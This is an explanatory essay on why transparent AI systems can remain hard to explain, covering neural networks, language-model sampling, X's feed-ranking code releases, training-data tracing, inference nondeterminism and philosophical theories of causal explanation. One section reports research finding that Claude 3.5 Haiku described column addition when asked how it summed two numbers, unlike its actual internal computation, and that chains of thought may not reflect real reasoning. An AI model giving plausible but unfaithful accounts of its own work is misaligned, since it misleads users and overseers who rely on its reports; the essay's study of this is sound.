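# Why a transparent AI system can still be hard to explain, and why plausible explanations can misdescribe how it decided

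## Two questions: how a system works, and why it decided this

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It deals with two questions that are easy to confuse. The general question is how people built a system and how it works, and the particular question is why the system gave a certain output to a certain person.

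A refused loan shows the difference between the two questions. Suppose a bank scores applications with a model trained on past loans, and publishes everything about it: the program code, the old loan records, the numbers inside the model and a log of every calculation. A rejected applicant can find out that the model estimates the risk of default from forty facts about a person, that engineers fitted it to 200,000 earlier loans, and that the bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds 20 per cent. Her estimate was 23 per cent, and she can rerun the calculation at home and get the same result. The published material fully explains how the system works. But she wants to know whether the bank refused her because of her two years of self-employment, her address, or only the combination, and that isn't written anywhere in the files.

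Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) make the same distinction in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, using the example of a rejected loan. They call knowledge of a model's general patterns "global" and knowledge of the reasons for one decision "local". They suggest that people need global knowledge for science or for detecting bias, and local knowledge when they want a particular decision justified. In law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi also separate explanations of a system's functionality from explanations of specific decisions, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*.

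Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* points out that one can also explain a single output without understanding all the relationships inside the model. Naming one critically influential fact may be enough. A loan officer could truthfully tell an applicant that her address was the deciding factor without knowing how the model treats anyone else.

### What a learned system consists of

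In older kinds of software, a person writes the decision rule. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give an example from mathematics. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved that four colours suffice for any flat map, using a program that checked 1,834 graphs one by one. The run was far too long for a human to follow step by step, but Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which graph the program was checking and how, because it followed the method they would have used themselves. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned to sort colourable graphs from uncolourable ones and has not yet made a mistake. An observer might be able to tell which graph the network is processing, but nobody could generally say how the network evaluates it.

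A neural network consists of many small computing units arranged in layers, each layer feeding the next. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. If a unit in the bank's model receives 3 for income and 1 for debt, and its weights are 0.8 and −0.5, it passes on 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.9. (Real units also add a constant and usually put the sum through a simple curve.) The 1.9 is an activation, a number that exists only while the network processes this applicant. The network uses the same weights for the next applicant but produces different activations. The last layer produces the output, here the 23 per cent.

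Training sets the network's weights. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with further examples an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network, the measure of error and the method of adjustment, but they do not choose the weights, which contain whatever rule the finished system follows. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

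The training procedure itself is not mysterious. Students in a first machine-learning course often write one themselves, as Duede and Davey remark, and anyone with access to a trained network can look up the value of any weight in it. Engineers train networks because training succeeds at tasks where hand-written rules failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of image recognition, where the first layers of a network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces, although no programmer specified an edge detector or described a face. This leaves no specification to consult afterwards. A programmer who wants to know why an ordinary program refused an application can look for the line of code that refused it, but a trained network usually has no such line.

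### How a language model produces text

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which output text instead of scores. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model can then choose a token by sampling. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and a number below 0.44 gives "all", one from 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the", and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. If the first token was "all", "the" then has a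 probability of 0.77, so "all the" would follow in about one out of three runs with the same prompt and weights (0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34). The process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the reply.

A setting called temperature governs how much room chance has. If s(w) is the score that the network gives to token w, then at temperature T its probability is

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

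where the sum runs over all tokens. Treating the four words above as the whole vocabulary, and their probabilities as those at T = 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture show how much the choice of rule can matter. The prompt is "The city of Paris is". Always taking the likeliest token yields "the capital of France". Sampling among the likeliest tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability yields a remark about the city's stunning architecture, and sampling with no restriction yields "accordion Tuesday gravel". The examples are there to amuse students, but the point carries over to serious cases. Part of the answer to "why did it write this?" may be a random draw, and someone who did not record the draw cannot recover that part.

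The input may also be longer than the user thinks. Operators generally put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin note that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. A user who asks why a reply took a certain tone may never have seen the instruction that set it.

Language models get their weights, which are adjustable numbers, in several stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across enormous amounts of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each error. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model further on instructions with suitable responses, on pairs of replies where people or other models marked the one they preferred, and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.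 Every stage changes the weights, but none adds a readable rule for answering questions. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so what it picks up in a conversation exists only in the text and the activations, and is gone when the conversation ends.

Many current models write a long text in the form of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended it line by line. A model with one went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

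A model generates a chain of thought in the same loop as any other text, and each token becomes input for the tokens after it. This can help because the model computes its answer from a longer text that includes intermediate results. The chain of thought also reads like a record of how the model arrived at the answer, but it may not be accurate. The defence of "sugar cube" suggests how easily a model can produce fluent reasons for anything.

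### From access to explanation, and from a good story to a true one

The social network X provided a real, though partial, example of disclosure in January 2026, when it released code for the system that ranks posts in its users' feeds. PPC Land reported that, according to the system's documentation, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A neural network now uses a user's likes, replies and shares to predict how likely that user is to engage with each post. A user who reads the code to find out why a certain post headed her feed will therefore find instructions for running a network, but no rule about posts like that one. The release left out the network's weights and data, and researchers called it a redacted version that gave little insight into how the system operates, Dataconomy reported. But more disclosure does not by itself explain a system's output.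 Even with the missing weights and data, somebody would still have to work out why that post came first.

An explanation of a system's answer, even one the system gives itself, can be plausible without matching how it reached that answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the activations inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other computing its exact last digit, which then combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the columns and carrying the one. That method gives the right sum, but it doesn't match what the researchers saw. Their technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the model may have used more than these two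 paths. Anthropic says the mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic in some other way.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the output. People who use explanation methods often can't tell whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of such methods. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and people who liked the methods may have been more likely to reply, though that would, if anything, make these answers more striking.

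### Three words without agreed meanings

The literature uses "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) uses "interpretability" for how a system works and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for both, and reserves "transparency" for how people design, test and govern a system. OpenAI defines interpretability as methods for understanding why a model produced a given output, which the white paper calls explainability.

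Nor is usage settling down. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 people from industry and academia, and seven of them regarded interpretability and explainability as interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent. The trouble goes deeper than labels, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as an explanation in the first place. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model go through 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 77 per cent proposed a new method, and 11 per cent contained any formal definition of what the explanations were supposed to achieve. (In a spot check of 25 of its answers, the language model agreed with the human readers 88 per cent of the time.)

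In what follows, transparency means access to a system's code, training data, weights and run records, any of which may be open while others stay closed. Some philosophers would prefer a broader definition. Duede and Davey call a trained network opaque even when its weights are open to inspection, because nobody can make out the procedure it follows. Here such a network counts as transparent, and how hard it is to understand is a separate question. A single-case explanation, which technical authors call a local explanation, is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular input. It is post-hoc if a tool or the model itself produces it in a separate step after the decision, and it is a rationale if it states reasons in ordinary language. Claude's account of carrying the one was both post-hoc and a rationale. "Interpretability" and "explainability" appear below only in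 titles and in the established names of research fields.

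## What can be visible in a transparent system

People who ask for transparency may want different things. A bank could give the rejected applicant the design of its model, the source code, or a log of the run that scored her. Creel (2019), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three corresponding kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Each requires more than access, so someone who can read the code but can't work out how it produces the result lacks structural transparency. A person can have any one of the three without the others.

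### Algorithm, code and run

Whether the algorithm explains a refusal depends on where the algorithm came from. If a bank refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income, that rule and the applicant's file explain the refusal. A trained model follows a rule that nobody wrote. In Creel's example of a network that labels images, an observer with the weights and a new image could trace the response of every unit and predict the label. The observer still wouldn't know why the network got the label right, or how much each unit contributed.

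Programs written by hand can become opaque in the same way. Programmers build up climate models over time by joining separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. They also add local fixes, known as kludges, which have no theoretical justification and exist only to make the parts work together. After enough kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm in the model's description.

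The code can also depart from the algorithm by mistake. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same function with two standard software packages, and comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Anyone who had explained an affected number by citing the equations would have been wrong, because a bug had partly caused that number.

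Some causes of an output can be seen only in a particular run of the program. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, so that a correct program returns a corrupted measurement. Creel includes problems in the input data among these causes. Courts in the United States have used risk scores that estimate, partly from prior arrests, whether a defendant will reoffend. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that bias, but it won't be visible in the algorithm or the code.

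A record of the run is the most relevant to the applicant's question, because it covers only her case. If the bank's software dropped a zero from her income, the record would show it, and she would have her explanation. But if nothing went wrong and the system is a neural network, the record would give her only a very long list of multiplications.

### Following a calculation by hand

In his work on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys took a view close to the idea that a person who can follow every step of a calculation understands its result. In his 2009 definition, which Creel quotes, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". So the same model can be opaque to an applicant but not to an engineer, or opaque to the engineer on Monday but not on Friday. The definition doesn't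 settle which elements are relevant, and that question is most of the applicant's problem.

Humphreys also stressed that computers work too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that speed hardly matters, since anyone can examine a finished run at leisure. The real obstacle is the length of the calculation. In a 2016 paper, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A loan model that multiplies forty facts by forty weights and adds up the results is simulatable, because a person with a calculator could do this in half an hour. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly one multiplication per weight for every token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need nearly 13,000 years to produce one token.

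Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the forty-weight loan model, a weight of −0.5 on debt means that each extra unit of debt takes half a point off the score, but in a deep network most weights connect one nameless unit to another. Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" concerns the learning procedure. The applicant could learn from it how the bank's model was trained, but not why the model scored her as it did.

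Creel argues, against both Humphreys and Lipton, that following one path from an input to an output does not make a whole model transparent. That path might be the easiest in the program, such as one where a failure leads straight to an error message. The objection is fair if the aim is to understand the system, but it matters less for the applicant, who only needs to follow her own path. A model that was both simulatable and decomposable would serve her fairly well, because she could see how much each fact had raised or lowered her score. Deep networks are neither simulatable nor decomposable, even when all their files are open.

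Often a system's files are not open, and it can then be hard to tell why the system is difficult to understand. The usual division of the causes comes from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, who separated deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert can make up for missing training. Neither disclosure nor expertise removes what Burrell describes, in a passage that Creel quotes, as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Burrell's division helps with the case of X, which withheld much of its system in January 2026 and released more of it over the year.

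### X's feed, release by release

On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish all the code that decides which posts X recommends, and to do so again every four weeks, PPC Land reported. The code appeared on 20 January. In outline, X's software gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, filters out some of them, and passes the rest to the neural network that predicts engagement, called Phoenix. Phoenix gives each post a separate probability for each action, such as a like, a reply, a repost or a report. According to the documentation that X (2026) supplied with a later release, the software then computes

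score = Σ weighting(action) × P(action),

where the sum runs over all the actions, and sorts the posts by score. X calls the fixed multipliers "weights", but they sit outside the network and are not among the numbers it learned in training, so "weightings" is less confusing.

The January release contained this formula but not its weightings, the network weights or the training data. As heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out, a reader could tell that a block counted against a post and a reply counted for it, but not how much each counted.

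Twitter, as the company was then called, had disclosed more about the weightings in 2023. That code was heavily redacted too, but *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reported that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered 75. The formula in the 2023 documentation already multiplied predicted probabilities, although Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the old system added up real likes and shares and the new one uses predictions. The larger change is that X has since removed the inputs to those predictions that its engineers had designed by hand. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm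 Published*, noted that this can hide preferences for particular accounts. He said earlier versions openly revealed preferences for Musk's own posts, whereas the new one leaves the selection to a learned model.

A published multiplier may not show how much it changes a post's reach. In 2023, Twitter's ranking formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned against concluding that these posts reached two to four times as many people. Reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the ranking, so the true effect could be smaller or larger and would vary with the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the effect, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

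X's users had begun to post advice drawn from the January code, for instance that video does well or that switching topics hurts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released, and that the release gave a false sense that outsiders could audit the system. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever its code. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks for his research, couldn't reproduce the feed without the trained model.

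X later supplied some of the material these complaints said was missing. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, calls January's release readable but not runnable. An update on 15 May added a trained two-layer "mini" version of Phoenix that outsiders could run. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that on 13 August X published the weightings, the filtering rules, the code that trains and serves Phoenix, and synthetic data for experiments.

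A reader can calculate a score from the August weightings. The calculation below uses invented probabilities and leaves out most of the actions the formula covers.

| Action | Predicted probability | Weighting | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Share by copying the link | 0.002 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Report | 0.00005 | −234 | −0.0117 |
| Total | | | 0.1283 |

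If the user doesn't follow the post's author, the software multiplies the total by 0.75, which gives about 0.096. Users soon misread the weightings, claiming that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added a note the next day explaining that the formula multiplies the weighting by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports. That chance is on average less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so without a large multiplier it would barely affect the total.

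The August release did give users explanations for some individual cases. The system drops any post older than 48 hours, so a user who wonders why a three-day-old post never appeared can find the reason in the code. X also began testing a tool that shows people which labels on their account or posts might limit their visibility. In a statement quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, X says that people should be able to find out for themselves "why they see particular content". That is a reasonable hope for filters and labels, because people wrote those rules.

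It is much less reasonable for the ranking. A user with every figure in the table could tell that likes and replies contributed most to the score, but not why Phoenix put the chance of a like at 0.10 rather than 0.02. That number depends on how the network processes her whole history of likes, replies and shares. Thickstun said of the January release that such decisions were moving beyond the understanding of X's own engineers, who already have the weights and the data.

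A published version may also differ from the one that ranked a given post. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary by Mick from early December 2026, traces the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August through four changes to −55.72. Explaining how a post was ranked in September therefore requires September's weights. Mick also found code that denies points to posts that fish for replies, but the switch that turns it on was missing from the public files, so he couldn't confirm that it was in use. This is one user's reading of a large codebase, made with the help of the chatbot Claude. Still, outside reviewers would be useful because of gaps like these, which more disclosure or a trustworthy inspection could close.

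### Training data in full view

Fully open language models remove almost all secrecy. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes both the weights and the training data of its OLMo models, so a user who wonders where a sentence came from can search everything the model learned from, if the search is fast enough. The training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

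*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this in about four and a half seconds per reply, using an index prepared in advance. The index in effect takes the text that starts at each position in the training data and sorts these texts alphabetically. Every occurrence of a given phrase then sits next to the others, so a computer can find them without reading all the data, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

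After OLMo writes a reply, OLMoTrace searches for the longest stretches of it that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those made of the least common tokens, about 23 stretches for a reply of 450 tokens, because matches on common phrases such as "at the end of the" are not very informative. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. In one example, OLMoTrace found OLMo's sentence dating Seattle's Space Needle to the 1962 World Fair verbatim in the training data and linked to the original web pages. In another, it matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", from a story OLMo wrote in the style of Tolkien, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

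The match does not show that OLMo wrote the phrase because of the fan fiction. Liu and colleagues say that nobody should interpret the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output, or even as evidence for its claims. They chose word-for-word matching on the assumption that similar documents are likely to have been influential, but the tool doesn't test that assumption. When more than ten documents contain a phrase, it shows ten of them at random, so the documents shown may have had no more to do with the reply than the ones left out. OLMoTrace also searches after the reply is finished, whereas chatbots that search the web before they answer use the retrieved pages as part of their input.

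A document can also influence an output without matching it word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code in which only the variable names had been changed. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the true source no longer ranked first, even though it was still in the index.

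Matches may also fall outside the part of a reply that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B, where each response contained reasoning, a decision and an explanation. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the reasoning, 12 per cent in the explanation and about 1 per cent in the decision. The decision's small share may be partly due to its length, since a few words leave little to match. Someone who wanted to know why the model had judged an act to be wrong would still find sources for its phrasing but almost nothing on the verdict.

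Finding out whether a document caused a reply would require retraining the model without it and checking whether the reply changed. This is impractical for billions of documents, so training-data attribution methods try to estimate the result instead. The oldest, influence functions, use the mathematics of training to calculate how much each example affected a given output, but Liu and colleagues call them intractable for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) addressed the causal question on a smaller scale. In its test, researchers train an existing language model further on a set of abstracts and identify the facts it gets right only afterwards. An attribution method then has to find the abstracts responsible. This design ensures that something in the new material made the difference, which a search for matching words cannot do.

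So the open data show whether a phrase was available for the model to learn and where it occurred, which helps with checking a fact or spotting a copied passage. But the user asked why the model produced the phrase. That is hard to say even with open data, partly because the experiment is expensive and partly because thousands of documents may each have contributed a little.

### One prompt, 80 answers

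It seems that a user who keeps the prompt and has the model's weights should be able to produce the same reply again and study it. But the software draws tokens at random, so the reply may differ. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw. The formula for temperature would then divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, tested whether this is enough. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8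 with "New York City".

The cause begins with rounding, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a machine that keeps three significant digits, where 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, has too many digits to store. On such a machine, the order of addition matters. If it adds 1000 + 4 + 4 from the left, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the other 4 and gets 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real machines keep more digits, so the differences are far smaller, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions.

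Thinking Machines found that when a language model produces text, the graphics chip does not add up the results from its many cores in whatever order they finish, although that is a common explanation for why the order varies. The same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave exactly the same result each time.

The order of the additions depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. A busy server has many requests in a batch, so it can give each core whole sums to compute. A quiet server has fewer sums than cores, so the software may split a long sum among several cores to keep them working, then combine their partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the result.

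Usually this makes no difference, because the leading token is well ahead. When two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digits can put the other one in front. The model then continues from a different text, and later near-ties can divide the replies further, which is how one split at the 103rd token could end in 80 versions. The user can't predict this, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Keeping their requests from influencing hers in the ordinary sense would not help. For example, X designed Phoenix so that the posts it scores together can't affect one another's scores, but this doesn't fix the order of the additions.

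Thinking Machines wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. A different chip or software version can still change the numbers the model computes.

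To reproduce a language model's reply exactly, an operator needs the prompt, the weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings, any random draws, and the versions of the hardware and software. The operator also needs the batch sizes from the run, unless the model used routines whose results don't depend on them. A loan model has a milder version of the same problem. Rounding doesn't affect the decision for the applicant with an estimate of 23 per cent, because the bank's limit is 20, but it could for someone whose estimate was almost exactly at the limit.

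Rounding explains why the eight replies with "New York City" differed from the other 992, but not why the two phrases were almost equally likely. More often, rounding makes other explanations harder to test. Suppose a user suspects that one word in her prompt changed the answer, so she deletes it, runs the prompt again and gets a different reply. Unless she first shows that the original prompt gives the same reply every time, she can't tell whether the reply changed because of the missing word or because the server was busier.

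## What an explanation of a single decision has to say

An output can be hard to explain even without missing files, sheer size or rounding. Suppose the bank replaces its model with a simple published rule that approves anyone who passes at least two of three tests of income, debt as a share of income, and length of account history. The bank refuses an applicant who fails all three. She can check the result by hand in a few seconds, so the decision is fully transparent to her. But if she asks why she was refused, there are several correct answers.

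David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash on an icy road at a blind corner, with a bald tyre, a drunk driver and another car approaching. Each of these was a cause, and so was the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. If one person blames the tyre and another the drink, they may agree about what happened but be interested in different parts of the history, such as the part somebody could have fixed or the part that deserves blame. The whole history is too long to tell, so every answer to a why-question is partial.

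On this view the applicant already has some explanation, because Lewis counts negative information as explanatory and the published rule establishes that the bank did not consider her address. Under the old model, she couldn't have ruled this factor out. What more she needs depends partly on what she knows, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) treats an explanation as relative to the knowledge of the person asking. If she has just read that she failed the income test, for example, repeating that result would not explain anything more to her.

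### Why this and not that

The explanation she needs also depends on what she means by the question. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton discusses a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not stocking enough food. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine that year and not in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why there was one in India and not in other countries. Philosophers call such questions contrastive, and call the alternative that did not happen the foil. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation and concluded that people ask why-questions this way even when they don't state the foil.

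Suppose the income test requires £30,000 a year, and the debt test allows debts of up to 40 per cent of income. The applicant earns £24,000 and owes £12,000, which is 50 per cent of her income. The bank approved her brother, who also failed the debt test but passed the other two. If she asks why the bank refused her and not him, the answer is her income and her short account history. Her debts don't explain the difference, because he failed the debt test too.

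The bank had also approved her a year earlier under the same rule, when she earned £30,000 and owed the same amount as now, exactly 40 per cent of her income. If she asks why it has refused her now, the answer is that a pay cut made her fail two tests. Her account history doesn't explain the change, because it was too short last year too.

Lipton's condition is roughly that a good contrastive answer cites a cause with no counterpart in the case of the foil. Lewis had asked only for a cause that would not also have caused the foil, had the foil happened. Lipton objected that this is too easy to satisfy. The applicant's debts meet Lewis's condition because they contributed to her refusal and, being hers, would not have caused her brother's. But her brother also had too much debt, so her debts can't explain why the bank treated them differently. Lipton left open what to cite when there are several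 differences, as there are here. The applicant would have to pass both the income test and the history test to get her brother's result, but he would have to fail only one of them to get hers.

Not everyone accepts that all why-questions are contrastive. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people who are merely curious often ask plain questions with no foil in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions the philosopher Ruben's suggestion that older theories of explanation can handle contrasts well. The dispute matters little to the applicant. If she has no foil in mind, the default is to ask why the bank refused her rather than approving her. But as Miller notes, following Lipton, a full answer to that question has to give all the causes, which are hard to identify.

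### When no single failure made the difference

Lawyers use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. If the applicant had passed the income test, she would still have failed the other two, and the bank would still have refused her. The same goes for the debt and history tests. By this standard none of the three failures caused the refusal, although the bank would have approved her if she had passed all three tests. This problem is called overdetermination, which means that more causes were present than the outcome needed.

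In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl illustrate overdetermination with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when either match would be enough to burn it down. Halpern and Pearl apply the but-for test under altered circumstances, as long as the alteration doesn't interfere with the process that actually led to the outcome. If the second arsonist had not dropped his match, the fire would have depended on the first arsonist's match. Similarly, if the applicant had passed the history test, she would have had exactly two failures, and passing the income test would have got her the loan. Failing the income test was therefore a cause of the refusal, and by the same reasoning, so was each of the other failures.

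In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) proposed a stricter definition, which allows the other facts to be held only as they actually were. In the forest, the two matches together are the cause, and each match is only part of it. For the applicant, any two failures together are a cause, and no failure is a cause by itself. So if she asks whether her income caused the refusal, the answer is "yes" under the earlier definition and "only together with another failure" under the later one, even though the facts of the case are the same. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and that the best one can hope for is to show that it is useful. Other researchers have since revised the definition, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later versions.

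Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade causes instead of only sorting them into causes and non-causes. If k other things would have to change before a cause became decisive, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the figures for an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win it is 1. The applicant would have to pass one other test before her income mattered, so each of her failures has a degree of 1/2. These are not shares of the refusal, since they add up to 1.5. (Shapley scores, a different measure, would give each failure a third.)

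The pay cut, however, was a but-for cause of the refusal, because without it she would have passed two tests. So whether the refusal had a single decisive cause depends on whether we describe the case by the test results or by the events behind them. Halpern and Pearl accept this. In their framework, every causal claim is relative to a model, and someone has to choose which facts the model includes. They see this as an advantage, because people can then argue openly about which model represents the situation better.

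### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

Another approach, from researchers who apply logic to machine learning, is to find a decision's sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are, where no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. Failing the income and debt tests guarantees a refusal, even for someone with a very long account history. Failing either of the other two pairs of tests does too, so the applicant has three sufficient reasons. Her three failures together are not a sufficient reason, because any two of them already guarantee a refusal. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". Here, the complete reason is that she failed at least two of the three tests.

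A counterfactual explanation describes what would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have offered him one if he had earned £45,000. The explanation gives different values for some inputs, ideally as close as possible to the actual ones, that would have changed the output if everything else had stayed the same. The applicant who failed all three tests has three such explanations, since passing any two tests would have been enough.

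| Case | Sufficient reasons for the decision | Smallest changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails all three tests, refused | Fails income and debt; or income and history; or debt and history | Pass income and debt; or income and history; or debt and history |
| Fails income and debt only, refused | Fails income and debt | Pass income; or pass debt |
| Fails debt only, approved (the brother) | Passes income and history | Fail income; or fail history |

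The two columns contain the same pairs in the top row, but the other rows show that this isn't always so. A change can reverse a refusal only if it removes something from every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee the refusal. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that either column can be worked out from the other in this way. It follows, according to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), that a fact appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some smallest change. The two kinds of explanation therefore identify the same facts as relevant but group them differently.

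Counting tests is only one way to measure the size of a change. In practice, a pay rise to £30,000 would be enough for the applicant, since it would also bring her debts down to 40 per cent of her income. Without a rise, she would have to pay off £2,400 and also wait until her account history was long enough. The formal definition can miss this effect of a pay rise if the debt ratio is itself an input. Keeping the ratio at 50 per cent while her pay rises to £30,000 implies that her debts have grown to £15,000, which is an odd thing to assume. Wachter and colleagues allow for changing several inputs together so that the result is realistic. They also note that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful, because some facts about a person are harder to change than others. They leave open how to measure the size of a change.

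Some proponents of counterfactual explanations see a great advantage in the fact that these depend only on external facts, such as income, so nobody has to explain how the model works internally. But this also limits what a person can learn from them.

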